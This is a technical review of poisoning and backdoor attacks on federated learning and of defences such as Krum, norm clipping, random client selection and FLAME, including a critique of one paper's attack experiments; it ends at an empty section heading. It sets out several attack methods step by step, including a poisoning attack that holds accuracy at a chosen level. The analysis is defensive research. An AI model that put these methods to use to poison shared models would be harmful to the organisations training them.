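In ordinary federated learning, each client holds complete records about different people. In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different columns about partly the same people. For example, a bank might have their incomes, a hospital their diagnoses and a tax office their returns. The usual methods for vertical federated learning require the parties to match their records and exchange intermediate results for each person, which can leak private information.

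Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Federated Learning with Tabular Data Silos*, proposed a method in which clients exchange only model weights. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by comparing altered copies of the data. The method works as follows:

1. Each client sorts its columns by their correlations and fills in a row of zeros for every person it has no data on.
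2. It makes two copies of each batch of records and corrupts both by blanking out some values at random. It may also swap values or add noise.
3. An encoder network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a decoder network tries to recover the original record from it.
4. The client trains both networks to reduce the sum of three losses. One measures how badly the decoder recovers the record, one measures how far apart the two representations are, and the third is a contrastive loss.
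5. The server averages the encoder and decoder weights of all clients and sends the averages back for further training.
6. After training, each client discards the decoder, runs its data through the encoder and fits a simple classifier to the result. In the 2024 paper this is logistic regression.

Without attackers, the method worked fairly well. Ginanjar and colleagues measured it by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On a forest cover dataset, the method's average score was 0.527, compared with 0.367 for logistic regression on one client's columns and 0.561 for logistic regression on the whole table. On census income data, the three scores were 0.739, 0.674 and 0.811. In further tests, some clients had incomplete data, but the server still averaged every client's weights in every round. The 2024 paper therefore does not show how well the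 method works with small cohorts.

Step 5 is unusual because it averages weights that apply to columns with different meanings. The experiment divided the census table's 105 columns among five clients, with 21 each, so a weight that multiplies a person's age at one client may multiply weekly working hours at another. Sorting the columns helps, and without it the F1 score on the forest data fell from 0.531 to 0.387. But even with sorting, honest clients probably still send very different updates, and the differences last as long as the clients keep their columns. Norm limits and Krum have difficulty with such lasting differences between honest clients, so their results on images may not carry over.

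### The attack experiments

The 2025 paper tests a scaling attack on contrastive federated learning. The experimenters choose the malicious clients at random at the start. These clients train normally and then multiply their weights by a factor α. The server averages the weights of a random cohort. Ginanjar and colleagues deliberately left out other defences to test how robust the method is without them.

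| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Malicious share of all clients | 0, 0.2 or 0.5 |
| Factor α applied to the weights | 0.1, 0.5 or 2 |
| Selection ratio | 0.2, 0.8 or 1 |
| Runs per dataset | 19 |

The paper names eleven tabular datasets and reports results for ten, omitting California Housing. The datasets include the census and forest data from the earlier paper, and Epsilon, Yahoo and Year from public machine-learning benchmarks.

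Several details of the design are unclear. The paper defines the selection ratio in one place as the number of clients the server skips and elsewhere as the share it uses. Only the second definition makes sense, since the server could not train by skipping everyone. The printed algorithm has no selection step and averages every client's weights after each batch. The worked example has eight clients and gives the cohort size as int(8 × 0.2) = 2, but most programming languages would truncate 1.6 to 1. The cohorts at a ratio of 0.2 may therefore have contained either one client or two.

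The public code does not settle these questions. Its documentation, *Contrastive Federated Learning (CFL) for Tabular Data* (Ginanjar, Li and colleagues, 2025), marks "Attack and defense" as complete but lists no command-line option for setting the malicious share, α or the selection ratio.

### Counting the failures again

Ginanjar and colleagues measure the damage by the percentage of "failed" clients but do not define failure. Eight of the ten datasets have identical results. In each of them, the failure rate is 15.79 per cent whether the malicious share is 0.2 or 0.5, and 10.53 per cent at every value of α. It is 31.58 per cent at a selection ratio of 0.2 and zero at ratios of 0.8 and 1. The paper describes these rates as low and concludes that random selection is an effective defence.

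The paper does not give the total behind its percentages, but it can be reconstructed from the numbers. Two malicious shares, three values of α and three selection ratios make 18 runs with attackers, and one run without attackers makes 19. If every run had eight clients, as in the worked example, there were 152 client-run pairs. Every percentage in the paper's three results tables is then a whole number divided by 152. For example, 15.79 per cent is 24/152, 10.53 per cent is 16/152 and 31.58 per cent is 48/152.

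The next table applies this reconstruction to the eight datasets with identical results. It assumes that the run without attackers used all the clients.

| Group of runs | Runs | Client results | Failures | Reported rate | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious share 0.2 | 9 | 72 | 24 | 15.79% | 33% |
| Malicious share 0.5 | 9 | 72 | 24 | 15.79% | 33% |
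| Each value of α | 6 | 48 | 16 | 10.53% | 33% |
| Selection ratio 0.2 | 6 | 48 | 48 | 31.58% | 100% |
| Selection ratio 0.8 | 6 | 48 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Selection ratio 1 | 7 | 56 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On this reading, every client failed in every attacked run at a ratio of 0.2, and no client failed in any other run. The reported rates look low only because the paper divides each group's failures by the total for all 19 runs.

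Epsilon and Year differ from the other datasets: Epsilon had no failures, even at a selection ratio of 0.2, and Year had one more than the usual 48. The extra failure raised three of Year's percentages to 16.45, 11.18 and 0.66. It came from a single client in the run with a malicious share of 0.5, α = 0.1 and a selection ratio of 0.8. These figures support the reconstruction, because 0.66 per cent is 1/152 and the failure falls in the same run in all three tables. The ten datasets had 433 failures in total, 432 of them at a selection ratio of 0.2.

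These results do not support the paper's conclusion, because random selection did not reduce the number of failures in any of the experiments. At a selection ratio of 1, the server uses every client, so random selection provides no defence. There were still no failures, even when half the clients were malicious. Drawing 80 per cent of the clients could not improve on that, and drawing 20 per cent coincided with failure on nine of ten datasets.

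Ginanjar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is ineffective at a ratio of 0.2, and they describe training as stable at ratios of 0.8 and above. They also report that performance varied little between settings, with an average standard deviation of at most 0.1, but they calculated this figure after removing all the results at a ratio of 0.2. It therefore covers only the runs in which almost nothing failed.

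### Too few clients or too much poison

Training failed on nine of the ten datasets at a ratio of 0.2, but it is unclear whether the attack caused this. Small cohorts might have ruined training even without an attack. If the only run without attackers used all the clients, as a baseline normally would, then no run shows how small cohorts perform without attackers.

The failures may be due to the small cohort rather than the attacks, since they were the same for all three values of α and both malicious shares, although these attacks differ considerably in strength. A cohort of two covers only a quarter of the clients, which in vertical learning means about a quarter of the columns, so in each round the shared encoder moves towards whichever columns the server drew. A server that averages fewer clients may also need more rounds, and the paper does not give the number of rounds.

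Poisoning could still be the cause, because one attacker in a cohort of two supplies half the average, while two attackers supply a quarter when all eight clients take part. When half the clients are malicious, both members of a cohort of two are attackers in 21 per cent of rounds. If the server drew one client per round, an attacker would replace the model whenever it was chosen.

The results on Epsilon don't settle the question either. Training on Epsilon withstood both the small cohorts and the poisoning, and the paper doesn't explain why. Epsilon and Yahoo have the most columns, but training on Yahoo failed as it did on the other datasets, so the number of columns alone cannot explain the Epsilon results.

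The paper doesn't state the selection ratio of the run without attackers. If it was 0.2, the absence of failures in that run would suggest that poisoning caused the failures in the others, though this would still be only one run per dataset. The count of 48 failures also exaggerates the evidence, because all eight clients receive the same averaged model and are likely to fail together. Six runs failed on each of the nine datasets.

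### Why nothing failed at full participation

The absence of failures among all eight clients is also surprising. Suppose the clients have similar weights before the attack. If two of them double their weights, the average is 1.25 times as large as it should be, and after ten rounds without correction the weights would be more than nine times too large. If four clients multiply theirs by 0.1, the average shrinks to 55 per cent of its size each round and to about 0.25 per cent after ten. Under plain averaging, one would expect these changes to do some damage.

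*Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack* found that contrastive learning tended to make recommender systems more vulnerable to poisoning. It spread the items' representations more evenly, so an attacker could more easily move the item it was promoting close to popular ones. The finding may not apply to the experiments of Ginanjar and colleagues, because that attack had a specific target and recommending products differs from classifying table rows, but it does make it harder to assume that contrastive learning itself protects against poisoning.

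A simpler explanation is that this scaling attack does little harm to the final classifier. In a network of rectified linear units without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive factor only multiplies the output by a constant. Logistic regression can largely undo this by rescaling its coefficients. If the 2025 experiments scored clients as the 2024 paper did, a client could receive badly scaled weights and still classify correctly. Training would also correct part of the error between rounds, because a decoder whose output is too large or too small recovers the original records poorly.

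The attack therefore has a mild effect, although it makes large changes. Under the paper's own description, an attacker's changes must stay small and statistically similar to honest ones, and doubling all the weights hardly meets that requirement. The experiments include neither a norm filter, which might easily catch such an update, nor a sign-flipping attack, which could do much more damage.

### The bound on attack success

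The paper also gives a theoretical reason for drawing fewer clients. With p for the malicious share and r for the selection ratio, it states that

P(attack) ≤ p × r

It gives no proof and does not define what counts as a successful attack. The product is roughly the probability that one particular client is both malicious and in the cohort. But the relevant quantity for the server is the probability that the cohort contains any attacker, which is much higher.

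If two of eight clients are malicious and a cohort of two is drawn, the chance of drawing no attacker is 6/8 × 5/7 = 15/28. The chance of drawing at least one is 13/28, or about 46 per cent, while the stated bound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The next table gives the same calculation for every combination of malicious share and selection ratio in the experiments, with shares and ratios rounded to whole clients.

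| Malicious clients among 8 | Cohort size | Stated bound | Chance of at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| 2 | 6 | 16% | 96% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 79% |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 100% |

These figures cover a single round. With two attackers and cohorts of two, the chance of selecting no attacker in ten rounds is about 0.2 per cent.

An attack does not succeed every time the server draws an attacker, but this does not justify the bound. Success would depend on the strength of the attack, α, which does not appear in the formula. The bound also fits the results badly. It is lowest at a ratio of 0.2, where nearly all the failures occurred, and highest at a ratio of 1, where there were none.

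A second formula concerns convergence. If ω* is the best set of weights and ωₜ the weights after t steps, the paper states that

E‖ωₜ − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − ημr)ᵗ × ‖ω₀ − ω*‖²

where η is the learning rate and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Neither the malicious share nor α appears here, so the formula would promise convergence to the best weights even if every client were malicious. It also assumes strong convexity, a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have.

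Taken at face value, the formula implies that training converges more slowly with small cohorts. With ημ = 0.01, the error bound shrinks by 1 per cent per step at a ratio of 1 and by 0.2 per cent at a ratio of 0.2, so training at 0.2 would need about five times as many steps to reach the same bound. If all the runs had the same length, those at 0.2 may have stopped too early.

### What a sound version would need

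The most important addition would be to run the experiment without attackers at each of the three selection ratios, which would only raise the number of runs per dataset from 19 to 21. This would show whether cohorts of two can train the model at all, and each attacked run could then be compared with an honest run at the same ratio. Both should continue until the honest run stops improving, so that slow training does not count as damage from the attack.

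Failure also needs a definition, though the F1 scores of individual clients would be more informative than a count of failures. If a yes-or-no measure is necessary, a natural threshold is the score a client could reach with logistic regression on its own columns, because a client scoring below that would do better to leave the federation. Each setting also needs several runs with different random draws, since the outcome with cohorts of two may depend heavily on which clients the server chooses.

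Testing selection ratios between 0.2 and 0.8 would help locate where training breaks down. Testing a larger federation would show whether the ratio or the number of clients matters. The synthetic dataset in the 2024 paper has 1,600 columns, enough for 40 clients with 40 columns each. A ratio of 0.2 would give a cohort of eight. If training without attackers succeeded with cohorts of eight but failed with cohorts of two, the ratio itself would not be the problem.

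Some of the attacks should damage the classifier when the server applies no defence, because otherwise no defence can show a benefit. Obvious candidates are sign flipping, much larger scaling factors, and attacks designed to pass the rule under test.

Comparing random selection with the other two rules also requires more than eight clients. Krum needs at least seven clients to tolerate two attackers, so it cannot run on a cohort of two, and eight clients are too few to tolerate four attackers. In a federation of 40 clients with eight attackers, about 18 per cent of random cohorts of eight would still contain more than the two attackers Krum can tolerate. A cohort of 32 would always be large enough, because Krum could then tolerate 14 attackers, more than the eight in the federation.

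## How the three rules perform in wider tests

Most of the experiments so far tested one rule or one attack, under conditions that differ from paper to paper. A benchmark runs many rules under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FLPoison, tests each of 15 attacks against each of 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data. It also uses two training procedures, in which clients make either one local pass per round or five. This gives 2,040 settings.

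FLPoison includes all clients in every round, so it cannot show whether random selection helps. Zhang and colleagues published only each rule's average result over all attacks of a kind and each attack's average result over all defences, so their tables do not show how one rule did against one attack, such as Krum against sign flipping.

### Clipping and distance rules fail against different attacks

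Eight of the attacks are untargeted. The other seven are targeted: six backdoors and one attack that relabels training examples. The table shows averages over even and uneven data and both training procedures.

| Rule | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, targeted attacks, MNIST | Attack success, targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
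| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |

Norm clipping was the best of these six rules against untargeted attacks and nearly useless against targeted ones, although Sun and colleagues had recommended it against backdoors. The three distance rules stopped most targeted attacks, but on MNIST they did worse than plain averaging against untargeted ones. A likely reason is that most of the untargeted attacks were designed to pass distance tests, while several of the backdoors were not.

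Average accuracy across attacks can hide severe failures under a few of them. A rule that averages 60 per cent may have lost some accuracy under every attack, or almost none under most attacks and all of it under a few.

FLTrust was the best rule against untargeted attacks, with 92.0 per cent on MNIST and 72.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. It had the advantage of clean server data with the same distribution as the clients' data.

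Crude attacks were surprisingly effective. Averaged over all defences, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71 per cent without an attack, 50 per cent under random noise and 54 per cent under sign flipping. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it was still 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula for z, which gave too small a value for CIFAR-10. An attacker who tuned z by hand would probably do more damage. On MNIST, the same attack and sign flipping each reduced accuracy from 95 to about 58 per cent.

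In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under untargeted attacks, Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35 per cent and FLTrust's by about 1 per cent. Krum's condition allows at most 23 malicious clients among 50, so this test exceeded its limit by one.

### Uneven data and running time

The averages also conceal a large effect of uneven data. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks.

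| Rule | One local pass, even data | One local pass, uneven data | Five local passes, even data | Five local passes, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Norm clipping | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Centred clipping | 62.0% | 54.3% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Bulyan | 64.5% | 43.3% | 72.7% | 71.4% |

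With one local pass, the three distance rules each lost more than 20 points on uneven data and scored below plain averaging. Norm clipping lost only about two points. With five local passes, Multi-Krum and Bulyan lost very little, which fits the finding of Allouah and colleagues that more local steps average out noise in the updates.

This remedy is unreliable. On uneven MNIST data, Multi-Krum reached only 47.0 per cent with five passes, compared with 56.5 per cent for plain averaging. The five-pass runs also involved more training in total, so the number of passes per round may not explain the whole difference on CIFAR-10.

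Krum's low backdoor rates also come with lower ordinary accuracy. On uneven CIFAR-10 data with five local passes, its ordinary accuracy under targeted attacks was 55 per cent. There is little reason to prefer it in that setting to Multi-Krum, which reached 72 per cent and let slightly fewer attacks succeed.

Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and similar statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging on the small MNIST network. Clipping was faster than these rules. Averaging a small network takes so little time that even a factor of 53 may not matter, at least with small cohorts. Some other defences were far slower. DeepSight, for example, examines each returned model in detail and took about 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

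### How many clients can an attacker control?

Papers on untargeted attacks commonly assume that 20 to 50 per cent of clients are malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is unrealistic for large services. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25 per cent of the clients.

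Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on the share of malicious clients at about 0.1 per cent for attackers who can only falsify data, and 0.01 per cent for those who break into devices and write the updates themselves. Even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000. At the researchers' price of $25 each, that would cost $2.5 million, before paying engineers to keep up with changes in the app. They add that anyone with such access could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

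The tests used untargeted attacks with at most 1 per cent malicious clients. Populations ranged from 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server drew 25 to 50 per round. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Falsified data, 0.1% malicious | Crafted updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
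| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column does not support Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Crafted updates lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, although with 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent malicious, an attacker takes part in only about one round in 200. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller fall, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent, significant for a commercial service.

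Shejwalkar and colleagues make a stronger case for simple defences. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, 10 to 100 times the share they consider practical, attacks reduced accuracy under robust rules by less than 1 per cent in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as rules that need more computation. It also did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among 1,000 clients, norm clipping and plain averaging both reached 86.6 per cent, compared with 86.2 for Multi-Krum, 81.1 for Bulyan and 46.9 for Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore left Krum and Bulyan out of their attack tests.

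They also found that cohort size did not affect robustness. This is consistent with the earlier calculations for random cohorts, because a cohort of 50 will practically never contain a malicious majority when 1 per cent of clients are malicious.

The argument about shares is weaker for a small federation of organisations, where one compromised hospital among ten is already 10 per cent of the clients. In this setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that falsified data did no harm even under plain averaging. They did not consider crafted updates a major risk, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. This is a judgement about institutions, and it does not cover an outside intruder in a hospital's network, whom no contract binds.

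Their results are also weak evidence about backdoors, which they did not test. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 0.5 per cent of clients malicious, given enough rounds. The estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, and they date from 2021 and are based on surveys and conversations with practitioners. Someone planning a system now would need current figures for the cost of compromising clients.

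Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only crafted updates from a small number of attackers. The objection about the number of attackers is fair, because the results do not show what happens when an attacker controls a fifth of the clients. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested falsified data, so the objection that they considered only crafted updates is wrong.

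Later researchers have accepted some of the call for realism but still assume large shares of malicious clients. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors, draws clients at random and gives the server no clean data, but assumes that the attacker controls 10 per cent of all clients. In its largest population, 660,120 Twitter users, that would be about 66,000 malicious clients. Such a share is easier to believe in a federation of 20 companies, or in one where anyone can enrol as often as they like.

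### Backdoors against random cohorts

Dao and colleagues compared clipping and distance rules with random cohorts, which FLPoison did not do. In their main tests, the attack begins after the model has converged and lasts for 300 rounds, and every malicious client attacks whenever the server selects it. The next table gives the attack success rate over the last 30 of those rounds. Ten per cent of clients are malicious throughout, and the data are uneven. In the one-shot attack, each attacker takes part in a single round and scales up its update. Empty cells mark combinations outside the main comparison.

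| Data and cohort | Attack | Plain average | Norm clipping | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Fixed patch | 58.2% | 48.9% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Patch split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Edge cases | 46.6% | 46.8% | 32.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 31.9% | 60.5% |
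| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 | Fixed patch, one-shot | 99.4% | 0.0% | 75.8% | |
| FEMNIST, 30 of 3,550 | Fixed patch | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0.2% | |
| FEMNIST, 30 of 3,550 | Edge cases | 91.6% | 93.8% | 96.5% | |
| FEMNIST, 30 of 3,550 | Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 3.4% | |

As in FLPoison, norm clipping barely weakens a steady backdoor that uses the fixed patch, and Krum nearly eliminates it. A steady attacker does not need large updates, so a norm limit removes little. An attacker with only one round has to scale up its update, and clipping stops that attack completely.

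Dao and colleagues conclude that Krum fails against one-shot attacks because the scaled updates lie close to one another. Krum did fail on CIFAR-10, but in the same test on handwritten characters the attack succeeded only 0.6 per cent of the time. Dao and colleagues do not say how many attackers took part in the round. A cohort of 10 satisfies Krum's condition only if it has three or fewer attackers, so if there were more on CIFAR-10, Krum would be expected to fail.

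Under the steady attack, random cohorts of 10 rarely break this condition. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, a cohort contains more than three attackers in about 0.8 per cent of rounds, which is two or three rounds in 300. About a third of rounds contain no attacker.

Edge-case backdoors were much harder to stop, and on FEMNIST Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging. Attacks with optimised triggers beat every rule in at least one setting. They search for an input pattern that the current model already tends to misclassify. On CIFAR-10, such a pattern caused the misclassification the attackers wanted up to 60 per cent of the time before they had poisoned anything. Part of IBA's 100 per cent success rate therefore comes from a weakness in the trained model, which no rule for choosing updates could remove.

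In these tests, the server running Multi-Krum knew how many of each round's updates were malicious and discarded exactly that number, which no real server could do. Even with this advantage, about one malicious update in six got through. Dao and colleagues write that Multi-Krum held edge-case attacks below 20 per cent, but the figure in their table is 35.4 per cent.

The split patch is the clearest case in which random selection helped. Each attacker trains on a different part of the trigger, and the attack works best when all the attackers participate together. They did so in the original tests, where the attack was stronger than an ordinary backdoor. With random cohorts, Dao and colleagues found it much weaker under plain averaging, at 37.8 against 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 against 65.2 per cent on FEMNIST. Random selection did much less against the RING attack, which needs only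 two attackers in a cohort.

These comparisons all use fairly small image classifiers. *FedSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) extended benchmarking to federated language models. The image results may not carry over to language models, since norm limits that stopped backdoors on handwritten digits worked poorly on Reddit comments and tweets.

### Very small federations

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues tested Krum and Multi-Krum with 10 clients, five of them malicious (*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, 2025). The data were evenly distributed, every client took part in each of the 50 rounds, and the attack began in round 15. They did not test a clipping rule.

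Krum's guarantee requires 13 clients to tolerate five attackers, so it does not apply here. Krum still kept 97.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST under both sign flipping and random noise, and Multi-Krum kept about 98.3 per cent. Plain averaging fell to about 10 and 12 per cent. When the attackers falsified labels instead, Krum and Multi-Krum both dropped to about half their normal accuracy, and accuracy fluctuated sharply from round to round.

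With five honest and five malicious clients, Krum chooses the group whose updates are closer together. Random noise spreads the malicious updates out, so Krum chooses the honest group. Clients that all falsify labels in the same way can produce updates as similar to each other as the honest ones are, and Krum's choice can then change from one round to the next.

By this reasoning, sign flipping should also have succeeded in many rounds, because reversing two updates leaves the distance between them unchanged. Kritharakis and colleagues do not explain why it failed. It may have failed because the attackers reversed every gradient during local training, which would drive their models further apart than reversing the finished update.

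*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) also tested Krum with too few clients for its guarantee, which requires five even for one attacker. With only four clients, each update's score depends only on its distance to its nearest neighbour. Krum still cut a backdoor's success rate to 6.4 per cent on average over five runs, and to zero in two of them. Under untargeted attacks, its results varied more between runs than those of the median or trimmed mean. An operator trains the final model only once, and that run may turn out worse than the five-run average.

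### Why rankings change between papers

In FLPoison and BackFed, Krum is among the best defences against backdoors, but on CIFAR-10 the backdoor of Baruch and colleagues succeeded far more often under Krum than under plain averaging. The main difference is that Baruch and colleagues kept the malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones, whereas the attackers in BackFed know neither the aggregation rule nor anything about the other clients.

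An attacker can prepare an attack without seeing any honest updates. In *Bypassing Krum* (2026), three malicious clients per round build six reference updates from their own data and use them to train a backdoored update that Krum should select. The attackers in *XFED* do not even coordinate with each other.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed an attack that holds the model at a chosen accuracy, for example 10 per cent below normal. It works as follows:

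1. The attacker obtains a reference model with the reduced accuracy, for instance by stopping training early.
2. In each round, it measures the gap between this reference and the current global model.
3. It estimates how the global model responds to malicious updates by comparing successive rounds, so it need not know the aggregation rule.
4. It adjusts the next updates so that the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time and k sets the speed. With k = 0.1 per round, the gap halves about every seven rounds.

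Pan and colleagues report that the attack reaches its target under a range of robust rules, with the attacker controlling 10 per cent of the clients by default. Their proof requires the aggregate to change smoothly as the malicious update changes. Krum's aggregate doesn't change smoothly, because a malicious update has no effect unless Krum selects it, in which case it determines the whole result. Only the experiments therefore support the claim for Krum.

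Such an attack would rank low in a benchmark that measures lost accuracy, but it could be more useful to a business rival than one that makes the model unusable. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator who has never seen the model reach 85 per cent accuracy may assume that 80 per cent is the best it can do.

Rankings also depend on the share of clients that are malicious. When it is 1 per cent, as in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, almost any limit on an attacker's influence is enough, so the accuracy a rule loses when there is no attack matters most. By that measure, norm clipping looks best and Krum worst. At 50 per cent, clipping can still leave the attackers with half the total influence, while Krum may recover completely from the attack if the attackers' updates are scattered.

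Tuning can also change how the rules rank. Zhang and colleagues mostly used the settings from each method's original paper. With those settings, FoolsGold did not run on CIFAR-10, and the attack from *A Little Is Enough* was nearly harmless there. Norm clipping's performance depends heavily on its limit, so its score in any benchmark partly reflects the limit the experimenters chose.

Researchers who propose a rule naturally test it in conditions where it works. Kritharakis and colleagues compared Krum and Multi-Krum with their own method, which measures each returned model's loss on clean server data and keeps the group with the lower losses. On CIFAR-10, the server had about 5,000 clean images, as many as each client, and neither Krum rule could use them. They report that their method consistently outperforms the others, but on CIFAR-10 Multi-Krum scored slightly higher under falsified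 labels (65.1 against 64.9 per cent) and under noise (65.4 against 64.9). Zhang and colleagues and Dao and colleagues were not promoting a rule of their own in their benchmarks, so their rankings are more credible in this respect.

Some differences between published results come from programming errors. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after the image has been normalised, although a real attacker can only alter the original image. The published code for A3FL also allowed pixel values outside the valid range. Correcting this made the attack significantly weaker, though it still succeeded 97 per cent of the time against plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

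## Combining, testing and running the rules

None of the rules withstood every attack, so an operator will usually want to apply several in a fixed order. Each step below uses numbers from earlier steps.

1. State the largest malicious share of the population that training must withstand.
2. Choose a cohort size at which random draws almost never bring in more attackers than the later rules tolerate.
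3. Limit the norm of every update.
4. Apply a distance rule if its conditions hold.
5. Record whose updates the server excludes.
6. Skip any round that yields too few updates.

### The steps with numbers

Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients and its operator wants to withstand 100 attackers for 500 rounds. The 100 is a judgement that the operator can't check in any later step, but stating it makes clear the assumption behind the other settings. If anyone can enrol, checking identities to keep out fake accounts will probably help more than a better averaging rule.

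A cohort of 50 contains five attackers on average. The chance that any of the 500 cohorts contains more than 15, calculated exactly, is only about 0.4 per cent, so the server can set f, the number of attackers it assumes per cohort, to 15. This assumes that attackers make up 30 per cent of the cohort, three times their share of the population. A larger cohort would bring the two shares closer but would need more communication.

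Norm limits come next because they require little computation and reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. With f = 15, adaptive robust clipping would shorten the 21 longest updates. Some of these will come from honest clients with unusual data, and an attacker who inserts a backdoor gradually may send updates short enough to escape the limit.

A distance rule has the strictest conditions. With f = 15, Krum needs 33 updates, so a cohort of 50 is large enough. The proof for Multi-Krum applies only if the server keeps at most 17 of the 50 updates, which wastes the work of the other 33 clients. Honest updates must also resemble one another, and the server can check this by running the rule for a trial period without acting on its choices. If the rule would exclude the same clients round after round, the operator needs outside information to tell whether they are attackers. Where attackers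 are likely to be around 1 per cent of clients, there is little reason to risk excluding honest ones, since norm clipping alone protected the model about as well in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

The record of exclusions should continue after the trial. Huang (2026) points out in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems* that traditional client selection often overlooks participants with unique data, which makes the model perform worse. Average accuracy can hide this loss if such clients are few.

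The minimum number of responses for a round follows from Krum's condition. If 15 of the 50 invited clients are attackers and the server does not replace clients that fail to respond, at most 15 responses can come from attackers, so 33 responses are enough regardless of who drops out. Attackers could stay silent to make the server skip rounds, but if all 15 did so, the round would fail only if at least three of the 35 honest clients also dropped out. That is quite likely with phones, so a server that depends on them should invite more clients.

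### FLAME: direction, length and noise

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines three defences against backdoors, each aimed at a different kind of malicious update. An attacker who trains heavily on the backdoor produces an update that points in an unusual direction. One who scales up the update makes it unusually long. An attacker can also constrain training so that neither the direction nor the length of the update stands out.

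FLAME first groups the clients' models by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and drops those that point away from the main group. It then clips the remaining models at the median norm and adds Gaussian noise to the aggregate. The grouping method, HDBSCAN, does not fix the number of clusters in advance and treats isolated points as outliers. A fixed number would be easier to defeat. If the server always forms two clusters and the attackers plant two different backdoors, there are three kinds of model but only two clusters, so models with one of the backdoors will probably be grouped with the honest models.

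In the example cohort, no two honest updates are more than 0.08 apart in cosine distance, while the two crude malicious updates are at least 1.95 from every honest one, so the filter drops them. Clipping the other five at the median of all seven norms gives an average of (0.95, 0.10), almost the honest result. The hidden update (0.85, 0) points in the same direction as the honest (1, 0) and is shorter, so the filter keeps it and clipping leaves it unchanged.

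Nguyen and colleagues accept that some malicious updates will get through, so they add noise to erase what remains of the backdoor. Earlier defences of this kind set the amount of noise by trial and error, which is difficult when the server has no poisoned data to test on. FLAME instead calculates an amount that is proven sufficient, and it needs less noise because the filter and the clipping have already removed the strongest attacks. Noise with mean zero does not cancel a steady push in one direction, so this step offers little protection against the slow untargeted attacks.

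FLAME is designed to withstand attackers who control fewer than half the clients and know exactly how the server works. Nguyen and colleagues report that it removes backdoors with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, but that naively combining the same three steps works badly.

The FLAME paper says that its defense needs no assumptions about how data differ between clients. This is doubtful for the filter, because the client with rare data, which sent (0.1, 1.2), has a cosine distance of 0.92 from (1, 0) and would look like an outlier. Later attackers have also bypassed FLAME. In one test of the RING attack, the backdoor succeeded more often with FLAME than without any filter.

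### Selection that learns from past rounds

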